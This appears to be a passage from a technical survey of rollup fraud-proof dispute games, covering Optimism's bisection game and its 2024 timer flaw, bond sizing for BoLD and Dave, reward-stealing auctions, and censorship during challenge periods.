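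Extensions can make a game longer than two full clocks. In 2024, OP Labs engineer Adrian put the maximum at 16 days in *Protocol Upgrade #7*. A line of claims that reaches the bottom of the tree allows for 73 counters and a final step. If the first two of these 74 moves take 84 hours each and the other 72 take three hours each, the total is 384 hours, or 16 days. The longer allowances in today's settings would bring this to about 17 days. To get near the maximum, somebody must delay the moves on both sides and post a bond at every level.

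### Bonds that grow with depth

Optimism's standard bond for a claim at depth d is

0.08 × 1.09493ᵈ ETH.

The bond for a claim grows by about 9.5% per level, from 0.08 ETH at the root to about 1.2 ETH at depth 30 and 60 ETH at the bottom of the tree. The bond for opening a game is separate, and each chain sets its own.

Optimism's *Bond Incentives* explains that a move's bond should cover the cost of countering it. At the formula's assumed gas price of 200 gwei (billionths of an ether), the 0.08 ETH bond at the top of the tree buys 400,000 gas, about twice the gas needed to answer a move there. The 60 ETH bond at the bottom buys 300 million gas, about twice the gas needed to upload the largest permitted piece of data for a machine step.

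Optimism calculates that playing one line of claims from depth 1 to depth 73 takes about 691 ETH in bonds. The root claim's opponents post 361 ETH of this and its supporters post 330. The last four levels account for about 210 ETH of the total. An honest player who follows one attack to the bottom therefore has to lock up nearly as much as the attacker when defending the root, or slightly more when opposing it.

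Whoever made a claim that stands gets the bond back. If a claim falls, its bond goes to whoever made the leftmost counter that stands, meaning the one about the earliest state. At the bottom of the tree, the bond goes to the player who disproved the claim with a machine step. Players can withdraw the money only after the 3.5-day delay before the result becomes final and, in the standard settings, another 3.5 days.

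Delphi Digital's *Dispute Resolution Comparison for Optimistic Rollups (ARDC Research Deliverable)*, written for Arbitrum's DAO, warns that an adversary playing both sides could cause delay at no cost, because the winner gets the whole bond. But the attack is free only if the adversary's own account posts the winning answer, since an honest player who posts it first takes the bond. The report also suggests that clock extensions may allow further delay.

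Higher gas use on Ethereum could also make the bonds too small. CoinGape's *Ethereum Geth Developer Proposes Storage Changes as Glamsterdam Gas Costs Raise Concerns* reported that an Optimism contributor tested dispute moves under the rules of Glamsterdam, a planned Ethereum upgrade. The sampled moves used about 976,000 gas instead of 254,000. At 200 gwei, a root bond of 0.08 ETH would cover only 41% of the cost of one response. The bond would be sufficient up to about 82 gwei, though, and actual gas prices ranged from 0.08 to 8.3 gwei.

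### One honest player against two dishonest ones

Suppose the computation has eight steps, an honest player posts the true root, and A and B work together against that player. Each side has 84 hours with a three-hour extension, and the bonds from the top of the claim tree to the bottom are 1, 2, 4 and 8 ETH. The clock columns show the hours used on the line of play that contains the latest move.

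| Hour | Move | Clock of the root's side | Clock of the opposing side | Bonds posted so far (honest player, A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The honest player posts the root, with the true state 8 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 83 | A attacks the root with the true state 4 | 0 | 81 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 84 | The honest player answers A with the true state 6, a defence | 1 | 81 | 5, 2, 0 |
| 86 | A answers with a false state 7, also a defence | 1 | 81 | 5, 10, 0 |
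| 87 | The honest player disproves state 7 with a machine step | 1 | 81 | 5, 10, 0 |
| 100 | B attacks A's first claim with the true state 2 | 17 | 81 | 5, 10, 4 |
| 101 | The honest player answers B with the true state 3, a defence | 17 | 81 | 13, 10, 4 |

A risks nothing by giving the true hash for state 4, because it can still place the disagreement later. This move comes 83 hours into the game, with one hour left on the clock. The extension raises the remaining time to three hours, so the contract records 81 hours used. The same thing happens at hours 86 and 101.

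At hour 87, the contract starts from the honest player's state 6, executes one instruction and gets a state 7 that differs from A's. The machine step needs no bond and adds no claim to the tree.

B's claim attacks its own partner at a depth that belongs to the root's side, so it runs on the honest player's side of the clock, and the honest player's counter runs on A's nearly exhausted clock. Without the extension at hour 83, the honest player would have had one hour to answer B, or one minute if A had made its first move a minute before the deadline.

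The last clock runs out at hour 169, and the contract settles the claims from the bottom up. State 3 stands, so B's claim falls. The machine step has already defeated A's state 7, so the honest player's state 6 stands and A's state 4 falls. No challenge to the root remains. The honest player gets back the 13 ETH in bonds and wins 14 more, 10 from A and 4 from B.

### Freeloader claims

If the honest player had ignored B, the root would still have stood, because the claim about state 6 was enough to defeat A's first claim. But B's claim about state 2 would also have stood, and it lies to the left of state 6, so B would have received A's 2 ETH and recovered its own bond.

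Optimism calls such moves freeloader claims. A player who makes one counters a bad claim in the wrong direction, hoping to collect a reward. B's hash for state 2 is correct, but by attacking, B rejects A's state 4, which is also correct. Leaving a freeloader claim unanswered doesn't change who wins, but it lets an attacker recover money that should pay for the defence.

Optimism's *Honest Challenger (Fault Dispute Game)* sets out how honest software should respond to claims. The software works out the correct answer to every claim that needs one, whether or not anybody has posted that answer. It then counters every claim that opposes an honest one, and every rival claim at the same position as an honest answer or to its left. These rules aim to resolve the root correctly, return all of the honest player's bonds and award that player the bond of each claim it counters. They also ensure that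 an honest player never counters its own claim.

If B copied the honest player's answer exactly and posted it first, the honest player wouldn't need to post it. B would earn the reward for a useful move but would also have to put up the bond. If B copied the position but changed the hash, the honest player would have to counter B's claim.

The honest player ignores rival claims further to the right, some of which are impossible to counter. Suppose A had posted a false state 4. The correct response would be to attack with state 2, but B could defend with state 6 instead, moving the dispute into a stretch that starts from the false state 4. An honest player has no sure reply there, because the true computation never passes through that state. The leftmost rule makes this harmless, since the honest player still gets the bond for answering with state 2.

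### The timer flaw of 2024

Optimism put the game on its Sepolia test network on 19 March 2024. Three days later, Offchain Labs privately reported two serious vulnerabilities to OP Labs, one of Optimism's main developers, and supplied code for exploiting them. OP Labs confirmed both on 25 March.

Offchain Labs' *Security Disclosure* traces these attacks to the inherited clocks. A side earned "time credit" while its opponents had a move to make, and won the dispute once it had enough. A new claim inherited credit from its grandparent, even if a different player had posted the grandparent. A traitor could therefore place a false claim two levels below an honest one that had almost enough credit to win. With a threshold of 84 hours, a false claim that inherited 83 hours and 59 minutes would need only one more minute, and could win before anyone could answer it.

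One exploit defeated a correct claim, and the other got a false claim accepted. Offchain Labs concluded that the system was no more secure than relying entirely on the Security Council to step in. Offchain Labs develops a competing protocol, but OP Labs had confirmed the flaws.

According to the security firm Hacken, Optimism's repair replaced a single setting for the duration of the game with a maximum time for each side's clock and the extension near expiry. The test network received the update on 25 April, and Offchain Labs published its findings the next day.

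Offchain Labs reported that the changes stopped its two demonstration attacks, but it had not analysed the security of the modified protocol. Even a small change to a timer can open another attack, and the company had found and fixed more than one problem in BoLD while preparing its proofs. Optimism's specification argues more informally, by backward induction, that dishonest players should expect someone to contest a false claim and so have little reason to post one.

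### Launch, retreat and return

Permissionless games went live on OP Mainnet on 10 June 2024, according to Optimism's *Permissionless Fault Proofs and Stage 1 Arrive to the OP Stack* (2024). Adrian acknowledged in the proposal that gaining confidence in the game's complex logic would take time, so the Guardian could pause withdrawals, reject individual games or switch to a permissioned version.

The Guardian soon needed its power to switch. On 17 August, The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024) reported that the Optimism Foundation had returned the system to permissioned operation after three outside audits found vulnerabilities, though nobody had exploited them. A post under *Upgrade Proposal #10* points out that the change required no new contracts, because the original launch had included the switch.

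OP Labs engineer Mofi listed the problems in *Upgrade Proposal #10* and proposed the Granite upgrade to fix them. One problem let an attacker counter a valid claim with a computation that included one block too many. Another let an attacker get invalid data past the challenge window and into a machine step.

A third was a trap involving freeloader claims. An honest player might need to upload a large piece of data before countering such a claim at the bottom of the tree, but the challenge window for that data was longer than the clock extension. The player would run out of time and lose its bonds, even though the root claim still resolved correctly. Today's 27-hour allowance leaves room for the full 24-hour window.

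OP Labs chose not to have outside auditors review the fixes, reasoning that the Guardian could recover from any remaining bug without endangering users' money. One participant in the forum discussion objected that the fixes were to code that had already failed an audit. Another worried that frequent returns to permissioned operation would make the system depend in practice on the Security Council.

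Mofi planned to restore permissionless games with the Granite upgrade on 11 September 2024. They were back by 2026 at the latest, when Optimism's *Upgrade 19* described the existing permissionless game as the one that governed withdrawals. That upgrade kept the dispute game but replaced the program that recomputes disputed blocks. *Upgrade 19b* covered OP Mainnet, Ink, Metal, Mode and Zora, and handled Unichain separately. Between Granite and Upgrade 19, *Upgrade 16 Proposal* made the Security Council the only body allowed to invalidate games by default.

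An attacker no longer automatically loses its bonds when the Guardian blacklists a game. In 2024, Mofi argued that an attacker who exploited a bug deep in the tree would lose its bonds this way, but blacklisting now returns every bond to the person who posted it. The owner of the contract that holds the bonds can still seize them.

In April 2026, Optimism required all users of its honest-player software to install important security fixes. Later releases of the new program fixed soundness problems in its proofs.

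Optimism's *Upgrade 20* then proposed moving the games from block numbers to timestamps, so that one game could eventually cover several chains. Optimism expected to carry out the upgrade in September 2026 if its governance approved. According to an audit finding published by the security company Cantina, if an operator set up the new version with a starting point in the old format, the honest software would not join the game and a false claim would win unopposed. Optimism's official setup tool makes this mistake less likely by calculating the correct starting point.

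As of autumn 2026, OP Mainnet still appears to rely on the bisection game, although Optimism (2026) plans to replace it with validity proofs. Users can't tell whether they can take part in a chain's disputes just from its use of the OP Stack. Base's *Proof Contracts* now specifies a proof system of Base's own, though Base was one of the first chains due to adopt the permissionless game after OP Mainnet. New chains with Optimism's standard settings start with the permissioned game, in which only designated accounts can propose results or challenge them.

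## How large bonds must be and who can outspend whom

BoLD, Dave and the OP Stack game all let a defender with enough money win. The amount needed depends largely on the size of the bond. Large bonds limit the number of false claims, but the defender has to post a large bond too. For a protocol like BoLD, in which the defender fights all false claims at once, a short calculation gives the best bond size.

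### The square-root rule

Shoup makes this calculation for BoLD with a single level of commitments. Let T be everything the adversary can spend, B the bond on each claim, and P the path cost, which is what the defender pays to defeat one false claim from the first bisection to the one-step proof. An adversary that puts all its money into bonds can post T/B false claims. The defender pays P to defeat each of them and also needs a bond of its own, so it must have at most

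C = (T/B) × P + B

available. A larger bond lowers the first term and raises the second. The two terms multiplied together always give TP, whatever the bond, and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The best bond is therefore

B = √(TP), which gives C = 2√(TP).

Shoup assumes 26 bisections at 500,000 gas each, plus 300,000 gas to check a validity proof for the last step. At a gas price of 100 gwei, the path cost is about 1.3 ETH. He takes the adversary's budget of 3 million ETH from the Dave paper. Comparing bond sizes under these assumptions gives a best bond of about 2,000 ETH.

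| Bond | False claims the adversary can post | Cost of defeating them | Total, with the defender's own bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ETH | 1,000,000 | 1,300,000 ETH | 1,300,003 ETH |
| 100 ETH | 30,000 | 39,000 ETH | 39,100 ETH |
| 2,000 ETH | 1,500 | 1,950 ETH | 3,950 ETH |
| 20,000 ETH | 150 | 195 ETH | 20,195 ETH |

With about 4,000 ETH, the defender can hold off an adversary that spends 3 million ETH, a resource ratio of about 750. Half of the 4,000 ETH is the defender's own bond. The ratio therefore compares the adversary's spending with the money the defender must have available, most of which is returned if the defender wins.

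If the adversary's budget quadruples, the defender's cost only doubles, provided the designers adjust the bond. Failing to adjust it raises the defender's cost modestly. Against an adversary with 12 million ETH, the defender needs 9,800 ETH if the bond is 2,000 ETH, compared with 7,900 ETH at the best bond. Shoup's estimate has no separate item for the update moves that Alvarez and colleagues include in their formula, but even doubling the path cost would raise the defender's total by only about 40%.

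A cheaper path allows a smaller bond and a higher ratio. BoLD's bisections use a lot of gas because each one writes to new storage on Ethereum. The defender could fight every false claim in a separate match. This would repeat some bisections near the top, but Shoup estimates that the path cost would fall to 0.08 ETH. The best bond would then be about 500 ETH, the defender would need about 1,000 ETH, and the ratio would rise to roughly 3,000.

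### Bonds that rise with each claim

The square-root rule requires designers to guess the adversary's budget. It also makes an honest claimant lock up 2,000 ETH at all times, although attacks should be rare. Shoup describes an alternative from the BoLD paper that avoids both problems by requiring a larger bond for each further claim. The i-th claim needs a bond of iP, where P is the path cost. If P is 1.3 ETH, the hundredth claim needs a bond of 130 ETH.

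An adversary that posts N false claims pays

P + 2P + … + NP ≈ N²P/2.

In the worst case, the defender posts its claim last and needs a bond of about NP. Defeating the N false claims costs it another NP. A budget of T buys about √(2T/P) false claims, so the defender needs

C ≈ 2NP ≈ 2√(2TP).

Against 3 million ETH, this comes to about 5,600 ETH, around 40% more than with the best fixed bond, but nobody has to know T beforehand. The bond stays low during a small attack, but in a large one the attacker's own claims raise the bond for the next claim. Without an attack, an honest claimant locks up only 1.3 ETH.

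However, the first false claim costs the attacker only 2.6 ETH if the honest claim is already there. That sum covers the defender's gas, but it deters the attacker only if one false claim can do little harm.

### The price of extra levels

The square-root rule holds only for a single level. With several levels, each false claim can force the defender to post another bond one level down, so the defender's costs grow in proportion to the adversary's. Arbitrum's documentation explains that the designers can still choose the ratio. To make the adversary pay ten times as much in bonds as the defender, they set the bond at each level to ten times the bond at the level below.

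Arbitrum One requires a bond of 3,600 ETH for a claim about the rollup's state, 555 ETH for a commitment to big steps within a block and 79 ETH for a commitment to small steps. Each of the first two bonds is roughly six to seven times the next. Arbitrum calculates a resource ratio of 6.46, assuming a gas price of 500 gwei, which is five times the price Shoup uses.

At this ratio, defending against an attack that costs $1 billion takes about $155 million. An attacker with a budget of 3 million ETH would force the defender to find about 464,000 ETH, more than a hundred times what it needs with one level and a well-chosen bond. Larger bonds would raise the ratio, but according to Arbitrum, a ratio of 1,000 would require a bond of 1 million ETH, or $2.56 billion at the time, just to open a dispute.

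### "Proof of whale"

*Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, by the Cartesi developer Gabriel Coutinho de Paula, concludes that no choice of bonds makes BoLD reasonable for a large rollup. In the attack he calls "proof of whale", a whale (slang for somebody with very large holdings of cryptocurrency) wins by exhausting the defender's computers, access to Ethereum or money for bonds.

The attack on the defender's computers exploits BoLD's fixed deadline. Suppose a bond costs as much as renting one laptop. Attack and defence then cost the same, and the adversary wins if it can afford more bonds than the defender can afford laptops. A larger bond helps the defender by making the attack cost more than the defence.

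The adversary can also use up the defender's access to Ethereum, because every false claim that the adversary actively bisects takes a series of transactions from both sides. If the bond equals the cost of one side's transactions, the adversary pays twice as much as the defender, once for the bond and once for its moves. But an adversary that produces blocks, or has a friend who does, can include its own transactions without paying the going rate.

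If the bonds are large enough to make both attacks expensive, the whale instead tries to exhaust the defender's funds for bonds, using the levels as described above. This also creates computing work and transactions, so the defender needs enough bond money, computing power and transaction capacity at the same time. Coutinho de Paula compares the outcome to a majority vote by tokens, possibly weighted in the defender's favour.

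He illustrates the trade-off with an example in which $1,000 covers the hardware and transaction fees for any one challenge. Giving the defender a tenfold advantage then requires a lowest bond of $10,000, a middle bond of $100,000 and a top bond of $1 million. Few people could afford to take part, and an adversary willing to burn $1 billion would still force the defender to have $100 million ready. A hundredfold advantage would reduce the defender's requirement to $10 million but raise the top bond to $1 billion.

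Arbitrum's actual bonds are less favourable than those in this example. At the exchange rate in its documentation, a bond of 3,600 ETH was worth about $9.2 million, yet it gives an advantage of only 6.46. The lowest bond, 79 ETH, was worth about $200,000, compared with $10,000 in the example.

Alvarez and colleagues rely on high bonds to make the attack cost many times more than the defence, and on pooled funds to keep those bonds affordable. Arbitrum argues that a high bond doesn't exclude people of ordinary means, because the whole chain needs only one correct claim. The Arbitrum Foundation also plans to run its own claimant with community money.

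Pooling is a better defense than the raw totals suggest, because a winning defender gets its money back and an attacker doesn't. At 5% a year, locking up $155 million for four weeks costs about $600,000. But the defender must still raise the money in time, and contributors could lose everything if the pool runs short. Coutinho de Paula's argument therefore shows that one honest person with a computer isn't enough to secure three-level BoLD, though it doesn't show that an attack would succeed.

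### Comparing the designs

Nehab and colleagues compare Dave with other designs under an assumed attack that burns 3 million ETH. PRT-1L and BoLD-1L are single-level versions of PRT and BoLD, and BoLD-3L is the three-level version of BoLD on Arbitrum One.

| Design | Bond | Defender's expenses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 ETH | 7 ETH | 5 weeks |
| PRT-1L | 1 ETH | 1 ETH | 22 weeks |
| BoLD-1L | 1,000 ETH | 3,000 ETH | 1 week |
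| BoLD-3L | 3,600 ETH | 461,539 ETH | 1 week |

The defender gets both amounts back after winning. The tournaments are by far the cheapest to defend, but several of the figures need correction or explanation.

For three-level BoLD, the paper puts the defender's minimum at 13.4% of what the adversary is willing to burn, but it also says that an adversary with 6.5 times the defender's money can win, which implies a minimum of 15.4%. Both figures come from Arbitrum's ratio of 6.46 ETH spent by the adversary for every 1 ETH spent by the defender. At that ratio, the defender contributes 13.4% of the combined 7.46 ETH, which the paper wrongly gives as a percentage of the adversary's spending. The error doesn't affect the table, where 461,539 is 3 million divided by 6.5.

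The same confusion probably affects the paper's figure for the OP Stack, where Nehab and colleagues write that the defender needs at least 51% of what the adversary burns. They credit the estimate to Donno, a researcher at L2BEAT, but neither their paper nor the abstract of his Devcon talk includes a calculation. Taken literally, 51% would mean the adversary must spend almost twice as much as the defender. As a share of combined spending, it would mean the defender must spend slightly more than the adversary.

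The second reading fits the other evidence better. In *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, the Cartesi team's later summary, a 1 million ETH attack on the OP Stack also costs the defender 1 million ETH. Under Optimism's own bond schedule, the two sides post almost equal deposits along a full line of claims. The resource ratio is therefore probably close to 1, which is consistent with Coutinho de Paula's view that the defender has no real advantage in this game.

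Dave's 7 ETH seems wrong at first too. The defender plays up to three matches per round at about 0.05 ETH each, so its expenses are

3 × 0.05 × number of rounds.

For a million claims, the paper lists 67 rounds, which would cost about 10 ETH. When Shoup asked about the round counts, the Cartesi team said that they assume full censorship and that there are 20 fewer rounds without it. The remaining 47 rounds cost about 7 ETH. The table's expenses and five-week delay therefore apply to an attack without censorship. With full censorship, the defender may have to spend up to 10 ETH, plus the 3 ETH bond.

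The later summary lists Dave's delay as three weeks for an attack of 1 million ETH. At 3 ETH per claim, that amount pays for about 333,000 false claims, which would delay the basic version by almost five weeks. The three-week figure matches only the conjectured delay of the faster variant.

The assumed gas prices also differ between the designs. The Cartesi team assumes 100 gwei, because the weekly average had not exceeded that in the year before the paper appeared, while Arbitrum assumes 500. At 500 gwei, Dave's 7 ETH would become 35 ETH, which is still tiny compared with the cost of either version of BoLD.

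Shoup mainly objects that the summary compares Dave only with three-level BoLD, although BoLD too would need just one level if it used validity proofs. Against single-level BoLD, which the paper's table does include, the defender's advantage in Dave shrinks from about 46,000 times to about 400. At Shoup's exchange rate of $2,000, that is the difference between $20,000 and $8 million. A company or a pool could raise $8 million for a few weeks, but most individuals could not.

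A reader of the summary proposed a compromise in which PRT uses groups of 50 claims and each claim carries its unused time into the next round. A million claims would then take four rounds and just over four weeks without censorship. The reader calculated that the defender would play 196 matches, about the same as Dave's 201, but the figure for Dave again assumed 67 rounds. With 47 rounds, Dave needs only 141 matches. Coutinho de Paula found the reasoning sound but pointed out that groups of 50 could require 50 graphics processors to produce the final proofs. The reader replied that slower matches would avoid this but increase the total time to about 33 days, only slightly less than basic Dave.

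### The price of delay

Nehab and colleagues say that Dave would be secure with a badly chosen bond, or even with none. They set the bond at 3 ETH only to refund the defender. Shoup objects that this ignores the people waiting for their withdrawals. He argues that the bond should at least equal the harm from the 1.75-day delay that a single false claim adds in the faster variant.

Shoup's most cautious estimate assumes a bank run. In April 2025, the Arbitrum One bridge held about 1 million ETH. If all of it were waiting to be withdrawn and could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a 42-hour delay would cost the owners about 240 ETH, which he rounds to 200.

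After a reader asked about more ordinary conditions, he added two estimates. He had seen a couple of withdrawals of about 100,000 ETH within 90 days, apparently linked to the exchange Binance. Delaying one of them by 42 hours would cost about 24 ETH.

On average, though, users were withdrawing only about 270 ETH an hour. Arbitrum posts a claim every hour, so the first hour's withdrawals would wait an extra 42 hours, the next hour's 41, and so on. That adds up to about

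270 × 42²/2 ≈ 238,000 ETH-hours,

which costs 1.4 ETH at 5% a year. (Shoup's last line prints 476,000 ETH-hours, but his result follows from 238,000.)

In Dave's basic version, the extra delay is five times as long. The cost for average withdrawals grows faster than the delay, because more withdrawals pile up and each waits longer.

| Money waiting | Cost of 1.75 extra days | Cost of 8.75 extra days |
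|---|---|---|
| Bank run, 1 million ETH | 240 ETH | 1,200 ETH |
| One withdrawal of 100,000 ETH | 24 ETH | 120 ETH |
| Average withdrawals, 270 ETH an hour | 1.4 ETH | 34 ETH |

A 3 ETH bond exceeds the harm in only one of these six cases. The averages also make the bond look more adequate than it is, because the adversary can choose when to attack. If it waits for a withdrawal of 100,000 ETH, it can spend 3 ETH to cause 24 ETH of harm, a resource ratio of one to eight against the users. Users could split large withdrawals into smaller ones, but Shoup thinks a protocol shouldn't expect people to change their behaviour to avoid an attack. He also mentions costs that are hard to measure and admits that the right bond is "murky territory".

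The reader replied that very high bonds discourage participation. The table supports a middle position, because for the faster variant a bond of 30 ETH would cover everything except a bank run and still be far below the 3,600 ETH that Arbitrum requires.

Arbitrum sized its top bond for a bank run. It estimated that a week's delay would cost users $3.27 million in that case, recommended a bond of more than $3.7 million, and settled on 3,600 ETH, which was worth well over twice that. An attacker would therefore lose more than its victims even in a bank run.

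### Getting the money back

A bond has to pay for the defence as well as deter the attack. For a single-level version of BoLD with k halvings, Alvarez and colleagues require at least

bond ≥ k × cost of a bisection + cost of a proof + (k + 1) × cost of an update.

Each forfeited bond then covers the most gas its false claim can force the defender to spend. The researchers recommend a much larger bond in practice to discourage delay and exhaustion attacks.

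Once the contract has determined which claim is true, anyone can work out from the record which moves were needed to defend that claim and who made them first. A contract on Ethereum could use this to calculate refunds automatically, but that would be expensive. A contract on the rollup would be cheaper. Calculating the refunds outside the blockchain is cheapest, and anyone can check the result, but a committee or a vote of token holders has to approve the payment.

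An adversary might copy an honest player's move, get it onto Ethereum first and claim the refund. The honest side loses little, since the adversary has done useful work for it. Alvarez and colleagues designed the moves so that a duplicate changes nothing in the contract and so uses much less gas.

Arbitrum returns bonds automatically but handles gas refunds and the 1% bounty outside the contract. Defenders receive the bounty only after an identity check and a vote by the DAO. Arbitrum doesn't give defenders all of the forfeited money, because they would then waste resources racing one another to make the same moves.

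In an attack that costs $1 billion, the bounty would be up to $10 million, or about 6.5% of the $155 million needed for the defence. That is far more than the $600,000 the defence money could earn elsewhere in four weeks. But only the lower-level bonds qualify for the bounty, and payment depends on a vote after the danger has passed. For ordinary times, Arbitrum proposes an annual fee of roughly 3% to 4% of the bond for the active claimant.

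Dave's refunds are hardest to cover when there is only one false claim, because only one bond is available to pay for them. Nehab and colleagues set the bond at about 3 ETH, which they calculate as the defender's cost of playing three matches in each of 21 rounds. But a single opponent can play only one match per round, so Shoup puts the real cost at about 1 ETH, which the bond easily covers.

Nehab and colleagues suggest that the contract could use the locked bonds to pay for each bisection and proof as it happens, so that the defender doesn't run out of money partway through the dispute. The defender would then need only its own bond and its computers, however many rounds the dispute lasted.

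### When the winner earns nothing

Refunds and rewards protect a rollup only if they reach the people who did the work. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) describes how a dishonest claimant can prevent this even though it loses the dispute.

In Lee's model, the claimant has a deposit D, and both sides put up a further deposit g for the dispute. The first challenger to defeat a false claim receives αD + g, where α is the share of the claimant's deposit that goes to the winner. In the simplest attack, the adversary also controls a challenger. When an honest player challenges the false claim, the adversary starts another dispute with its own challenger and quickly loses to it. The reward returns to the adversary, whose net loss is (1 − α)D plus fees, or just the fees if α is 1.

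An adversary without a challenger of its own can sell the victory by auction to the honest challengers, promising the highest bidder that their dispute will finish first. To make the promise credible, the adversary deposits an amount equal to the reward in the auction contract, and the highest bidder receives it if another dispute finishes earlier. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid.

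All the challengers value the victory at nearly the same amount, so they bid away almost the whole reward. Lee assumes that their valuations are spread evenly over a small range μ just below the full reward. With n bidders, the winner's expected gain before the cost of taking part is μ/(n + 1), and the adversary's expected loss is

(1 − α)D + 2μ/(n + 1).

Suppose the deposits are 100 and 10 ETH, α is 1, the range is 1 ETH and nine challengers bid. The adversary forfeits 110 ETH but recovers about 109.8 ETH from the auction, so it loses only about 0.2 ETH instead of the intended 110. The winner gains about 0.1 ETH before gas and other costs.

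Lee concludes that joining the auction is worthwhile if μ/(n + 1) exceeds the cost of taking part. But μ/(n + 1) is the gain for a bidder who already knows they will win. Each of the nine bidders in the example has only a one-in-nine chance, so joining is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.011 ETH, rather than 0.1 ETH. Honest challengers may therefore stay away sooner than Lee's condition suggests. Their absence would spoil the adversary's auction but also leave fewer people checking claims.

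A larger reward makes the problem worse because the adversary can recover more of its deposit. Arbitrum's 1% bounty largely avoids this, but defenders depend on the Foundation and the DAO for the rest of their compensation. The OP Stack is more exposed because it pays the whole bond to the winning counterclaim.

One of Lee's remedies is to hold the reward in escrow until all disputes over the claim end, then distribute it by a fixed rule. The adversary would then gain nothing by letting a favoured challenger finish first. It could still watch for honest challenges on their way to Ethereum and submit its own alongside them for a share, so challengers might have to send their transactions privately.

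The other remedy hides the challenges. Players first post a hash of their decision combined with a secret number, and reveal the decision later. Nobody can copy a challenge before the deadline, and the contract can divide the reward among everyone who was right. This takes extra transactions, and posting a hash may itself show that somebody intends to challenge. Lee suggests regularly testing whether players are paying attention, which would give them a reason to post hashes even when nothing is wrong.

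*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, by Lee and two co-authors, examines how to divide rewards so that honest challengers break even and the adversary loses at least a set part of its deposit. If only one challenger can win and the adversary sells first place, its own challenger can always outbid the others, because the payment returns to the adversary. If block producers sell first place, competition uses up the profit that should pay for checking the claim. Choosing the winner at random avoids both problems, but the reward must then grow with the number of challengers, since each has only a small chance of recovering its initial costs. The paper counts BoLD and Dave among the single-winner designs because they reject duplicate moves.

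The researchers favour dividing the reward among all successful challengers and burning the rest of the deposit. If there are N challengers with costs of at most c each, and the adversary controls a fraction φ of them, the share α paid out must satisfy

Nc/D ≤ α ≤ (1 − η)/φ,

where η is the part of the deposit that the adversary must lose, and α can't exceed 1. With a deposit of 100 ETH, 20 challengers, costs of 1 ETH each, 40% of the challengers under the adversary's control and a required loss of 70%, any share from 20% to 75% would work.

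The minimum deposit still rises with the number of challengers, but the scheme removes the advantage of coming first. It also assumes that the adversary controls fewer than half of the challengers, which is hard to guarantee where creating identities is free. An adversary with enough Sybils could collect most of the shared reward, leaving the burned part of the deposit as its only unavoidable loss. The model covers a single challenge rather than a dispute with many rounds, though the researchers expect the same problems to recur at every stage.

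## Censorship and congestion during the challenge period

A defender with enough money for bonds and gas can still lose if its moves don't reach the base layer in time. The clocks in BoLD and Dave allow for about a week of censorship. Whether that is enough depends on how the adversary keeps the moves off the base layer.

Ethereum adds at most one block every 12 seconds. Validators, who lock up ether as a stake, take turns proposing blocks in a random order, and the others vote on which blocks count. An adversary that controls more than half of the stake can outvote any block containing a defender's move, which is called strong censorship. An adversary without any stake can bribe proposers to leave the moves out, which is called economic or soft censorship. It can also fill blocks with its own transactions, so the defender must wait or pay a much higher fee.

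### Why the usual period is seven days

The seven-day challenge period is meant to give people time to respond to strong censorship, according to L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*. An adversary with a majority of the stake can steal from an optimistic rollup by blocking every challenge to a false claim until the period ends, though it cannot take ether from an ordinary Ethereum account without the owner's signature. The remedy is a fork, in which the people who run Ethereum's software switch to a version of the chain that excludes the censors.

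L2BEAT allows one day to detect the censorship, and five more to agree on a fork, write the software and activate it. This leaves the defender one day to play the dispute game, which seems sufficient. A reply to the post estimates that the slowest move in Optimism's game takes up to three hours and the others usually less than five minutes each, so 35 moves would take about six hours.

The five days for the fork have less support. L2BEAT knows of no precise public discussion of how the response would work, and according to another reply, Ethereum's fork after the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund, took nearly a month. The adversary might also have enough stake left to attack again. If it starts with 76% of the stake and loses 51 percentage points in the fork, it still has 25 of the remaining 49, which is a majority. Contracts could extend their clocks after a fork, but Ethereum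 would first have to let them look up when the last fork happened.

An adversary can also use many short interruptions instead of one long one. If the defender has 35 moves to make and 168 hours on its clock, delaying each move by about five hours is enough to make it run out of time. The adversary can let its own clock run for five hours between delays. The seven-day timetable protects against this attack only if people notice the short interruptions within the first day.

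Ed Felten proposed in 2023 that a contract could look for strong censorship by counting empty slots, which are 12-second intervals without a block. If a majority rejects honest proposers' blocks, those proposers' slots stay empty. If 10% of proposers were honest, such censorship would leave about 69 of 688 slots empty on average, with about a one-in-a-million chance of 34 or fewer. A count that low would be strong evidence against sustained censorship over those 2.3 hours, while a higher count would only show that censorship was possible. Work on the idea stopped in 2024 because there was a way to attack it.

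Another suggestion is to build a detector into Ethereum itself and let rollups pause when it reports censorship. Its proposer warns that a detector that triggers too easily would let a weak attacker grief the rollups, and that one that is too strict could miss real censorship.

### Five days for some rollups

Some people have wanted a much longer challenge period. In the thread *Nearly-zero cost attack scenario on Optimistic Rollup*, one developer reports using two weeks in a prototype and suggests even months might be acceptable, because most users could swap their funds with someone willing to wait.

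L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* cut the minimum challenge period for its intermediate "Stage 1" rating from seven days to five, but kept it at seven for Stage 2. Stage 1 rollups already rely on a Security Council that can change their contracts immediately, so L2BEAT no longer requires them to withstand a majority attack on Ethereum as well.

One of the five days allows for an adversary that bribes proposers, and the other four allow for failures in the network that carries transactions to them. Based on past failures, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gives 12 hours as an upper limit, which is one-eighth of the four days. According to L2BEAT, Arbitrum One's period is only about 6.4 days because the setting assumed 13-second blocks, but blocks have come every 12 seconds since Ethereum switched to proof of stake. Arbitrum planned to correct this in the BoLD upgrade but left the correction out.

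Before settling on five days, L2BEAT made an estimate that assumed builders who assemble 99% of blocks refuse the defender's moves. A move then has a 1% chance of getting into each block, and it takes about 916 blocks, or three hours, for the chance of inclusion to reach 99.99%. Allowing three hours for each of 35 moves gives about 4.5 days. This is very cautious for a game with chess clocks, where quick moves make up for slow ones. The average wait would be 100 blocks, or 20 minutes, so all 35 moves would take about 12 hours on average.

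### A game of bribes

This estimate treats censoring builders as a fixed share of the total, but they may stop censoring if somebody pays them more. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, by Berger, Felten, Mamageishvili and Sudakov (2025), examines how much money each side needs in that case. Three of the four work at Offchain Labs.

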